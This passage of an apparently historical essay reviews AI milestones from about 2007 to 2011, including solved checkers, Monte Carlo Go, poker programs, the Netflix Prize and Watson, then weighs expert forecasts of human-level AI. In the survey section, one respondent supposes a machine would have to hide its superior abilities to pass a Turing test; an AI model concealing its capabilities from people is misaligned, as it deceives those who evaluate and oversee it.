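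The contests started an industry, but in 2007 driverless taxis were much more than a few years away. Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a safety driver until October 2020, thirteen years after the Urban Challenge, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

### Checkers

In July 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced that it had solved checkers. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

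A game can be solved in three senses. It is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved the result of perfect play, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if a strategy for achieving that result from the starting position is also known, and strongly solved if the result is known for every position that can arise. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) presented a weak solution of checkers. Their program never loses from the starting position with either colour, but the proof may not show how to win if the opponent blunders.

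Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, so the group worked from both the start and the end of the game. At the end, a player with the only piece on the board has won. Play from any two-piece position leads either to a one-piece position or to a repeated position, which is a draw. A computer can therefore work out the result of every two-piece position, use those results to work out the three-piece positions, and so on. By 2005 the group had the results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces.

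Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached a position in this database. That tends to happen quickly, because a player who can capture must do so. The search was also smaller because proving that Black cannot force a win requires considering every Black move but only one good enough White reply to each. The group had to solve just 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

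The forward search covered about 10¹⁴ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a search without the database would have had to cover about 10²¹ on very favourable assumptions, and that a database without the search would have filled about 10¹⁸ bytes. Combining the methods was therefore essential, but so was faster hardware. The group worked on the eight-piece database from 1989 to 1996, then stopped because the rest was too hard. When it started again in 2001, the same computation took a month.

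Jaap van den Herik, who edited a journal on computer games, called the result "a truly significant advance in artificial intelligence", according to *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007). Schaeffer's group claimed more specifically that the proof showed how far a program could get by searching with very little human knowledge. But the proof added more certainty than playing strength, since grandmasters had suspected for decades that checkers was a draw, and the group's program Chinook had been stronger than any human player since 1996.

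The method also requires exact rules and a manageable number of positions, which few problems outside games have. However, a bioinformatics company adopted the group's techniques for searching very large data sets quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues expected the board game Othello to be the next popular game solved, and a researcher announced a weak solution of it in 2023. The group's result was one of the less convincing steps towards human-level AI on the optimists' list.

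### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

A classical chess program looks some moves ahead and then scores each position with a formula, for example by counting pieces. This fails in Go, where players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player has about 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 37 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead. The best formulas judged positions about as well as a beginner, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012).

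An alternative is to play the game out to the end many times with random moves and count how often each side wins. Researchers tried this in the early 1990s, but other Go programmers treated it as a curiosity and for ten years not much happened, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts. The breakthrough came in 2006, when programmers combined random games with a search tree, a growing record of the moves already tried and their results. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

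1. It starts at the current position and follows the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each point.
2. When it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it finishes the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position in the tree that it passed through.
4. It adds the first new position to the tree.

The score has to balance moves that look good against moves that the program has hardly tried. A standard formula is

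score = W/N + C × √(ln T / N)

where N is the number of times the program has tried the move, W is how many of those games it won, T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and C is a constant.

Suppose the program has won 48 of the 80 games in which it tried move A (60%) and 10 of the 20 in which it tried move B (50%). With C at 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the program tries B next. If it loses, B's score drops to 0.71 and the program goes back to A. If it wins, B's score rises to 0.76 and the program tries B again. The tree therefore grows deepest along the most promising moves, and the program doesn't need a formula for judging positions.

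MoGo, a program from a largely French team, also credited a move with the result of every random game in which it appeared at any later point, because a good move in Go is often still good a few turns later. This gave quick, rough estimates for all moves, and it worked so well that the best value of C was zero. The theory behind the formula guarantees that the program will eventually find the best move only if it does some exploration, so MoGo's programmers gave up that guarantee for better play. The core method needed little knowledge of Go, but the strongest version used quite a lot, including patterns from expert games and some handwritten knowledge.

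On 7 August 2008, at the US Go Congress in Portland, MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, who held the second-highest professional rank, by 1.5 points. It ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer and had a handicap of nine stones, the usual maximum, which it placed on the board before Kim's first move. Kim put its strength at "two or maybe three dan", a good amateur level, according to the American Go E-Journal (2008). He had easily won two fast games against it, one with the same handicap and one with eleven stones, and lost another with twelve. He noticed that once MoGo was ahead, it played safe and even gave up stones. It played this way because its method counts wins and ignores the margin.

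Bob Hearn, who was in the audience, wrote that if computers kept getting faster, "the days of human superiority may be numbered", as quoted in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008). St. John (2008), in *computer Go*, a post to a cluster computing mailing list, answered that the win "isn't really historic", because nine stones is roughly like starting a chess game with an extra queen. The new method, using random games, also did not yet guarantee a strong program. MoGo did not enter the congress's computer tournament that week, and GNU Go, an older program that did not use random games, beat six opponents that apparently all did, according to computer-go.info's *2008 US Go Congress* (2008).

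Single games against people can overstate or understate a program's strength. In 1995 two trainee professionals each gave the program HandTalk 13 stones and lost. Three years later a middling amateur, who had spent many games looking for its weaknesses, gave a commercial version 20 stones and won, according to computer-go.info. *The Computational Intelligence of MoGo Revealed in Taiwan's Computer Go Tournaments* analyses MoGo's games from August to October 2008 and identifies a weakness in its corner play.

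Ranks on a Go server are better evidence, because they are based on many even games against people. Before 2006 the strongest programs ranked at about 6 kyu. By 2011 the program Zen had reached 4 dan, which put it in the top 5% of some 30,000 ranked players. That is a gain of nine ranks, each worth one handicap stone, in about five years.

David Doshay, the rival programmer who had suggested the match with Kim, said that day, "I suspect the next nine will fall quickly now." Professionals were still giving programs six stones in 2010 and four in 2013. The next nine stones took about seven years, until AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Faster computers were not enough to achieve this. Gelly and colleagues had already found that extra processors helped less than they hoped,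 because games run at the same time cannot use each other's results.

AlphaGo used deep neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, but it kept the tree search, and *Seriema* (2021) counts it among large-scale systems of this type. By 2012 researchers were also using the same search method in other board games, in contests where a program learns the rules only at the start, and in scheduling. Of the results here, this one best fits the optimists' reading, but the sceptics were right that the match itself proved much less than the headlines suggested.

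### Poker

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a program cannot simply search for the best move. It sometimes has to bluff, and to do so unpredictably. The University of Alberta's program Polaris played the simplest form of poker that people take seriously, with two players and fixed bet sizes.

Polaris's main new technique was counterfactual regret minimization, which *SpinGPT* (2025) calls a major breakthrough. The program plays against itself. At each decision, it calculates how much better it would have done with each alternative and adds the result to a running total for that action, called regret. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals. If calling has a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding less than zero, it calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Over many rounds, the average of its strategies approaches one that no opponent can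 beat in the long run. The full game was too big for this in 2008, so Alberta's programs solved simplified versions. Some press reports wrongly described the technique as learning from the hands that Polaris lost to people.

After narrowly losing to two professionals in 2007, Polaris played seven people from a poker-coaching website in the summer of 2008. To reduce luck, two people played Polaris at the same time with the cards swapped, so that Polaris held in one game what the human held in the other. A match of two 500-hand games counted as a draw if the totals differed by less than $25,000 in notional money (Harris 2008, *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch*). Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one.

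Johnson (2008), in *AI Beats Human Poker Champions*, called Polaris's win a "decisive blow" to humanity, while Ho, in *U of A computer wins poker competition*, called it narrow. Ho's description was more accurate, since Polaris finished $195,000 ahead in the results table published by the Alberta team, the Computer Poker Research Group (2008). If all six matches were the same length, that lead is about 0.03 big blinds (the larger forced bet, here $1,000) per hand over 6,000 hands. With ordinary dealing, the margin of error over that many hands would be about four times the lead. Swapping the cards reduces the margin, but would have to cut it to about a quarter to rule out luck. Before the 2007 match, AAAI, the main American AI society, had warned that even 10,000 hands might not identify the better player.

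A much better measure came after the Alberta group essentially solved this form of poker in 2015 with a program called Cepheus. A person could play against Cepheus for a lifetime without being able to show that it was imperfect. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports how much the group's old programs lost to Cepheus, and how much each would lose to an opponent that knew its strategy and exploited every weakness. The table gives both losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

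| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a perfect exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 (2003) | 75 | not calculated |
| Polaris (2007) | 26 | 276 |
| Polaris (2008) | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean (2010) | 11 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 8 | 106 |

Progress was fairly steady by the first measure. The 2007 version of Polaris, which lost, and the 2008 version, which won, differed by about the margin of error. By the second measure, Polaris still had large weaknesses. A professional hopes to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player, and an opponent who exploited the 2008 version perfectly could have won nearly five times that. The seven humans didn't find the weaknesses in the time they had.

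Later programs in the same line of research beat professionals at two-player poker with unlimited bets in 2017 and at six-player poker in 2019. In the late 1990s, Daphne Koller, whom the New York Times profiled in 2008, and a co-author had judged it "unlikely that we will ever be able" to solve full-scale poker. Researchers solved the smallest version that people play competitively about 17 years later. Uses outside games came more slowly, although Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, was already telling reporters about heat sensors in 2008.

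### Conversation and film ratings

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest based on a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge types messages to a person and a program without knowing which is which, then tries to pick the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000, judges would get this wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. At the October 2008 contest at the University of Reading, the winning program, Elbot, fooled three of twelve judges, or 25%.

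Elbot would have passed Turing's figure if it had fooled one more judge, and the near miss made headlines. But with only twelve judges, the result is compatible with a true rate of fooling judges between about 5% and 57%. Elbot matched the judge's words against patterns that its programmer had written and returned prepared replies. It also joked about being a robot, which made odd answers easier to excuse. Many researchers thought the contest rewarded tricks, and in 1995 Marvin Minsky had offered $100 to anyone who could get its sponsor to stop holding it.

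In this case the sceptics were right about the method. Programs eventually became good at the test, and in a 2025 experiment judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. But GPT-4.5 was a large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text, and prepared replies contributed practically nothing to it. A rising Loebner score in 2008 would have been a poor predictor of when or how programs would become good at the test.

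The Netflix Prize had much clearer rules. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict hidden ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Its program scored 0.9525, so the target was about 0.857. Netflix based the public ranking on one half of the hidden ratings and the prize on the other, and Kaggle later used a similar split.

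The most useful method, matrix factorization, describes each film and each customer with a short list of numbers that the program learns from the ratings. One of a film's numbers might measure how violent it is, and the customer's matching number how much they like violence. Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, a customer rates films 0.3 below average, and a film is rated 0.5 above average. If the film's numbers are 0.6 and 0.4 and the customer's are 0.8 and −0.5, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28. The predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.28, or about 4.1 stars.

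The best team had improved on Netflix's program by 8.4% after one year and 9.4% after two. The winners reached 10.06% in July 2009 by blending hundreds of models, and a rival team with the same score lost because it submitted twenty minutes later. Netflix never used the winning blend, since the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It did use two methods from the first year: matrix factorization, which became standard in recommendation systems, and a kind of neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto. The first year supports the view that research was progressing, because it spread a method that generalised, while the next two support the view that it was stagnating, because they were mostly heavy engineering for the last percentage point or so.

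### Watson

In February 2011, IBM's program Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, over two games. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. The show's clues are full of puns and hints and can be about almost anything, so winning looked much more like general intelligence than playing checkers did.

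Watson combined many methods to answer a clue. It analysed the clue to identify the kind of answer needed, then searched about 200 million pages of stored text for candidates, often finding hundreds. More than a hundred small programs scored the evidence for each candidate, for example by checking whether dates fitted or whether a passage used similar wording. A statistical model trained on old clues weighted these scores by their reliability and combined them into one estimate of confidence. Watson pressed the buzzer only if this estimate was high enough.

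Watson ran on 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores. It received each clue as text while the humans read it and heard the host, and the producers left out clues with pictures or sound. Its fast, consistent buzzer timing also helped, since all three players often knew the answer. Watson famously answered "Toronto" to a clue under the heading "U.S. Cities". The philosopher John Searle argued in the Wall Street Journal that Watson had not understood the questions, its answers or even that it had won. Researchers were often more generous, and Bowling and colleagues rank Watson with the chess computer Deep Blue as a milestone.

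IBM shared the optimists' reading and tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser. A cancer centre in Texas shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million, and IBM sold most of its health-data business in 2022. Watson's confidence estimates depended on an archive of thousands of clues, each with one short, undisputed answer, and no such archive exists for medical questions. The later programs that answer questions on any subject are large neural networks that learn from text and do not need a hundred separately built scorers. Watson was an advance on earlier question-answering programs, but little later work built on its design.

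### What a list of successes leaves out

The apparently steady progress in these results, about one a year, doesn't show how often AI projects succeeded. People compile such lists from announcements, and failed projects are rarely announced, so the lists don't show how many projects were attempted.

The number of announced successes can rise because more groups are trying. If ten groups a year attempt something spectacular and a fifth of them succeed, there will be two announcements a year. If sponsors then pay for twenty groups, there will be four, and progress will seem to have doubled even though each project is as likely to fail as before. Announcements may also become rarer while the field improves, if groups move on to harder problems.

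Organisers also choose which feats to attempt, and they prefer tasks that seem just within reach. Netflix set its target at 10%, and IBM picked a quiz whose answers are mostly names and titles that a search can find. There was no million-dollar prize for a program that could run a household. A list of met targets therefore partly reflects how well people chose the targets.

Lists of results also tend to omit the conditions. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, states that Polaris "defeated a team of professional poker players" in 2008 without mentioning how close the match was. An earlier result in checkers was similarly exaggerated over the years. Arthur Samuel's learning program won a single game against a capable player in 1963, and people eventually came to believe that computers had solved the game.

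Selection affects public contests less because their results include the losers. In the DARPA Grand Challenge, all 15 robots failed in 2004 and 18 of 23 failed in 2005. If Stanford had built Stanley privately, a failure might have gone unreported. The server ranks in Go and the poker programs' losses to Cepheus do give a rate of progress, but only for one game each, and there is no sensible way to average a Go rank with a poker score.

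Counting failures would not show whether AI research was stagnating either, because some failures are temporary. A careful list of failed projects in 2000 would have included Monte Carlo Go and the attempt to solve checkers, both of which later succeeded.

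## Estimates of the distance left to human-level AI

Around 2010, estimates of when AI would reach human level ranged from about twenty years away to never. People had to rely on estimates because contests in checkers, Go and poker did not measure how far the field still had to go.

### Schank's argument

In the essay announcing his change of mind, Schank starts his argument from the claim that people are unaware of most of what they know. They speak correctly without being able to explain how, and new experiences remind them of old ones because they index their memories without noticing. When they give reasons for a decision, they have usually worked them out afterwards.

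Schank argued that AI researchers had tried to build intelligence from the small part of their knowledge that people can state. His main example was expert systems. Human experts get faster as they learn more, but these programs got slower as engineers added rules. Schank thought a machine with human-like intelligence would need sound intuitions, its own goals, a personality that grew out of its experience, and even dreams. He therefore expected special-purpose machines, such as one with information on every past shipping accident and its cause. He did not expect human-like AI in his lifetime or his grandson's.

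The claim about unstated knowledge is plausible, but the claim about AI's methods fits the 1980s much better than 2008. Statistical programs such as Jelinek's were already capturing some unstated knowledge, at least for narrow tasks, and Schank gave no reason why the approach couldn't work more widely. He also set a very demanding target, since a machine might do the full range of human intellectual work without dreaming. Schank still believed in very intelligent machines that would be unlike people.

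The argument also doesn't imply any particular length of time. Someone could accept every step and still expect researchers to find the missing method in twenty years.

### Many small innovations or a few deep insights

Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years in AI research, quoted Schank's essay on his blog in May 2008 and added a reason to expect a long wait. He wrote that veteran researchers think human-level AI needs a very large number of small innovations. By his account, they have a rough sense of how many are needed and how fast they arrive, while people who look for one big idea mostly rediscover old ones. Hanson said this was close to his own view when he left the field.

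The reasoning amounts to a division:

years left = innovations still needed / innovations found per year

If human-level AI needs another 1,000 innovations and researchers make five a year, it is 200 years away. Researchers who had watched the field for decades could judge the yearly rate fairly well. The number of innovations still needed was much harder to judge, because nobody had built a human-level AI. If only 200 are needed, human-level AI is 40 years away.

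Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Schank had simply replaced an optimistic guess with a pessimistic one, as he wrote in *A Premature Word on AI*, a blog post of 31 May 2008. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that hoped to build an AI able to improve itself. He argued that anyone who knew which insights were missing would already have them. In his view, AI seems very hard because nobody knows how to build it, but that ignorance is a reason to allow for a wide range of dates, early as well as late.

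Yudkowsky also thought the field lacked deep insights, and gave the treatment of uncertainty as an example. Researchers had invented one makeshift logic after another, each more complicated than the last, until Bayes' rule and Pearl's networks supplied a general structure. He expected AI to need more insights this deep. He thought university departments were badly placed to look for them because they reward work that reliably leads to a publication.

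Yudkowsky's other reply drew on human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, each new special-purpose ability took a great deal of natural selection to produce. An observer would have expected this to continue, but one line of apes developed brains that could invent guns and spacecraft without having been selected for those tasks. Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to evolution before humans. They had to build every special-purpose system separately, and their experience gave little indication of how fast AI would progress once somebody found a general method.

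Hanson answered that the human case fits his view too. Human intelligence may need many small innovations and a few big ones, and our ape ancestors may have lacked only one of the big ones. AI researchers could instead have all the big ideas but few of the small ones. He also thought Schank and other veterans deserved more trust than Yudkowsky gave them, because an expert's judgment can be sound even if the expert can't explain the reasons for it. Schank made much the same point about experts.

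The evolutionary argument shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that one was near in 2008. Hanson's appeal to experience is also fairly weak evidence about dates. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) report in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that experts' forecasts of when AI will arrive look no different from other people's. In the field's early years, the best-qualified people were badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked their work in 1965, was right about many of the difficulties, but he went too far when he suggested that computers were near their limit.

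Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the debate until 2013, and by then they also disagreed about hardware. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and maybe on one from 1996. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, judges Hanson right about hardware and Yudkowsky right about Cyc, which Hanson had considered promising.

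Hanson was right about hardware, which weakens the case for a long wait before human-level AI. If progress depends on computing power, it can speed up whenever somebody buys more computers, so the rate at which researchers found small innovations before 2008 is a poor guide to future progress.

### Hanson's poll

In August 2012 Hanson attended a conference on uncertainty in AI. In 1991 he had presented a paper on probability at the field's main international conference, where one listener asked how his work could be AI if it used maths. By 2012 the field had accepted mathematical methods. The demonstration that impressed Hanson most was a program that watched simple videos and described them in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true, and 8% both true and about something important in the video.

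In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in the areas he knew best, AI had come 5–10% of the way from where it was twenty years earlier to human-level abilities. He had noticed no acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Until 2017 he kept asking experts he met elsewhere the same question about their own subfields.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, then

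years left = 20 × (1 − f) / f

The formula gives 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%. The table applies it to the answers Hanson recorded, as listed in the *Hanson AI Expert Survey* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and others | Probability | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
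| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
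| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
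| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig, the textbook author, who by then worked at Google, agreed with Faltings about constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a list of conditions, as SAT solvers do) and with Cardie about language. He told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that answering deeper questions still had far to go.

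Nobody in the poll reported acceleration in 2012 or 2013. From mid-2015, all three people who commented on the pace said it had accelerated, beginning in about 2011 at the earliest. This is some evidence that people in the field saw no unusual speed-up in the late 2000s.

### What the extrapolation assumes

Hanson's conclusion was more cautious than the formula's result. He wrote that the field probably had at least a century to go at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. Even this conclusion depends on several assumptions.

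A forecast based on Hanson's question assumes that the distance is measurable, but the question gave no unit. Researchers could have thought of test scores, problems solved or ideas still missing. The forecast is also very sensitive to small answers. Answering 5% instead of 10% adds 200 years, and few people could tell which was right for their subfield when the total distance was unknown. The distance left in one subfield also isn't the distance to human-level AI. Programs had surpassed people at constraint satisfaction in the 1990s without coming close to doing the rest of a person's work.

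The formula also assumes linear progress. Suppose instead that a subfield covers 5% of the distance in the twenty years before the poll and that its speed doubles every twenty years. It then covers 10% in the next twenty years and 20% in the twenty after that, and reaches human level about 68 years after the poll rather than 380. In the twenty years before the poll, it would have covered about 2.1% of the distance in the first decade and about 2.9% in the second. A researcher looking back might easily miss that difference and report no acceleration.

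Hanson's sample was small and far from random, because he asked people he happened to meet. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) tries to explain why experts put human-level AI thirty or forty years away but also said that twenty years had covered only 5–10% of the distance. She suggests that Hanson may have found unusually slow subfields, or that something about him "inspires modesty or agreement", since the answers matched his own view. Another of her explanations favours Hanson. People asked when a project will finish tend to be too optimistic, and they usually do better if they reason from how similar work went, which Hanson's question encourages.

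In 2016, AI Impacts ran a larger survey, asking machine-learning researchers how much of the distance to human-level AI their area had covered since they started working in it. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same kind of extrapolation to 107 of the answers and gives a median of 36 years from 2020, compared with 372 for Hanson's poll. Two-thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating.

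Experience accounts for part of the gap. The median was 24 years for people with less than ten years in their area, 86 for those with at least ten, and 142 for the eight people with at least twenty. The more experienced researchers may have had better judgment, or newcomers may have worked only when progress was faster. When AI Impacts asked these researchers directly for the date by which there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, their median was 36 years from 2020. So the puzzle Grace noticed seems to have come more from whom Hanson asked, and when, than from the form of his question.

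In the 2016 answers, people who named machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, while people who named a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44. This is odd, because if machine learning as a whole reached human level, its parts should have reached it too. The inconsistency is another reason to doubt that anyone was measuring a real distance.

Hanson wanted people to judge each subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier. This is a sensible precaution against redrawing a subfield's boundaries around whatever succeeded. But it leaves out subfields that didn't exist yet, and it assumes that every old subfield is necessary for human-level AI. If a new method makes hand-built representations of knowledge unnecessary, it no longer matters that work on them had covered only 10% of the distance.

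### Kurzweil and computing power

The best-known optimist was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on programs that recognise speech and printed text. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that the "singularity" would follow by 2045. The singularity is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people rapidly design still better ones.

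Some forecasters estimate how much computing the human brain does, then extend the trend in the price of computing to find when a machine that powerful will be affordable. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), for example, puts the requirement at 100 trillion instructions per second and predicts that robots will start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power have relatively little effect on the forecast, as long as the trend in prices continues. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and matching the brain takes a thousand times more of it than expected, the machine becomes affordable about ten doublings, or 15 years, later. A million-fold underestimate would delay it by 30 years.

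Even a fast enough computer would still need the right software. Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, gave these hardware extrapolations very little weight, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He quoted the remark that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that fends for itself outdoors. He also cited a 2015 calculation that, by a method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, hardware equal to a human brain already cost about $3 an hour. If that was right, hardware alone had not been enough to produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky, who was not sceptical about AI, had made the same objection in 2008.

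Kurzweil's shorter forecasts did better than his critics might expect but worse than he believed. Armstrong and colleagues split the description of 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. Of the 531 judgments, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one review of his own and 127 of 147 in another.

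Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. They also thought the gap between this score and the one Kurzweil gave himself showed that he made poor use of feedback. The result supports his belief that computing would keep growing exponentially, but it is much weaker support for his date for human-level AI, which also assumes that software will keep up.

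### Doubts from engineers and from the AI profession

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published a largely sceptical special issue on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, argues that a 25-year timetable "grossly overestimates the speed of technical progress". Its main reason is that neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness. It also accuses believers of choosing dates early enough to save themselves from death. Some of them may have done so, but that would not show that their forecasts were wrong.

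The issue is weak evidence about the state of AI research, because it mainly disputed the idea that people would soon upload their minds to computers and live forever. One can reject that idea and still expect rapid progress in AI. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objected to the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Brooks (2008), in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, denied only that powerful AI would arrive in a sudden "big bang", and thought it was already evolving alongside people.

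The AAAI panel is better evidence of what leading researchers thought. Eric Horvitz, the society's president, convened it in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Sebastian Thrun, Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng. They met in California in February 2009 after months of discussion by email and phone.

The interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, supports both sides of the 2008 dispute. It describes a field with "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" whose scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing, given earlier hopes, but it also describes improving methods and faster arrival of practical applications. The panel gave no date for human-level AI. As a whole, it doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design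 ever more intelligent computers, and some members wanted researchers to define the idea better.

The panel had some reason to sound calm, since it wanted to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. But its view of the pace was probably sincere, because a professional society gains little by admitting disappointment. About five years later, its co-chair Selman reported in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that many AI researchers had changed their minds and that progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically". The main reason was that machines were at last starting to see and hear. He added that researchers had not anticipated the success of deep learning, and that many had moved away from neural networks.

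### Surveys of experts

Survey results from these years varied widely depending on who took part. In 2006 the organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary AI conference polled a hand-picked group of academic researchers, most of whom did not work on human-level AI. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years for computers to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

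*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI. Most of them expected it fairly soon. They were likely to be optimists, since few people choose to work on a problem they consider hopeless. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) describes a poll that 35 people answered at an Oxford conference on the future of machine intelligence in January 2011. Only about half of them worked in AI, robotics or computing.

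The table gives the median year participants gave for each probability of success. It includes a later survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, which Muehlhauser considered the only one without serious problems in how it chose participants. The 2009 figures, from AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, are for passing a Turing test, while the others are for human-level AI.

| Survey | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
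|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Most-cited AI scientists, 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the Oxford poll, dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI ran from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that it was impossible. Participants in 2009 also disagreed about the order of milestones, and if abilities can arrive in almost any order, no single number describes the distance left. One participant argued that a machine would do Nobel-quality science before it passed as human, because passing would require it to hide its superior abilities. Another thought that a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child.

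Muehlhauser suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Less than ten seems too soon if nobody can see a route, and more than fifty sounds overconfident. He also noticed that the typical forecast seemed to get about a year later every year. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how much progress AI was making in the late 2000s, though they show there was no consensus among experts that human-level AI was at least a century away.

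### Which estimates later events contradicted

Most of the forecast dates are still in the future, so later events mainly test the reasoning behind them. The assumption of a constant rate has held up worst. If AI covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level AI between 1992 and 2012 and kept to that pace, it would have covered only 8.5–17% by 2026, which is hard to believe now that general-purpose models can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems. Even Cardie's 20% for language, among the most optimistic answers in Hanson's poll, implied a wait until 2093. But the experts may still have been right about the twenty years they had seen, since progress may have been slow then and sped up later.

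Schank's prediction that AI would produce only special-purpose machines has also failed, since one model can now do many kinds of intellectual work. His essay has held up better in not ruling out machines that are very intelligent but unlike people.

Some optimists turned out to be too cautious. The enthusiasts of 2009 gave a 50% chance that a program would pass a Turing test by 2040. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, though some of the enthusiasts may have had a harder test in mind. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not arrived, but it now looks much more reasonable than an estimate of several centuries.

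IEEE Spectrum treated mind uploading and machine intelligence as parts of one prophecy and dismissed its 25-year timetable. That dismissal has so far held up for mind uploading but looks much too confident for machine intelligence, which has advanced much faster.

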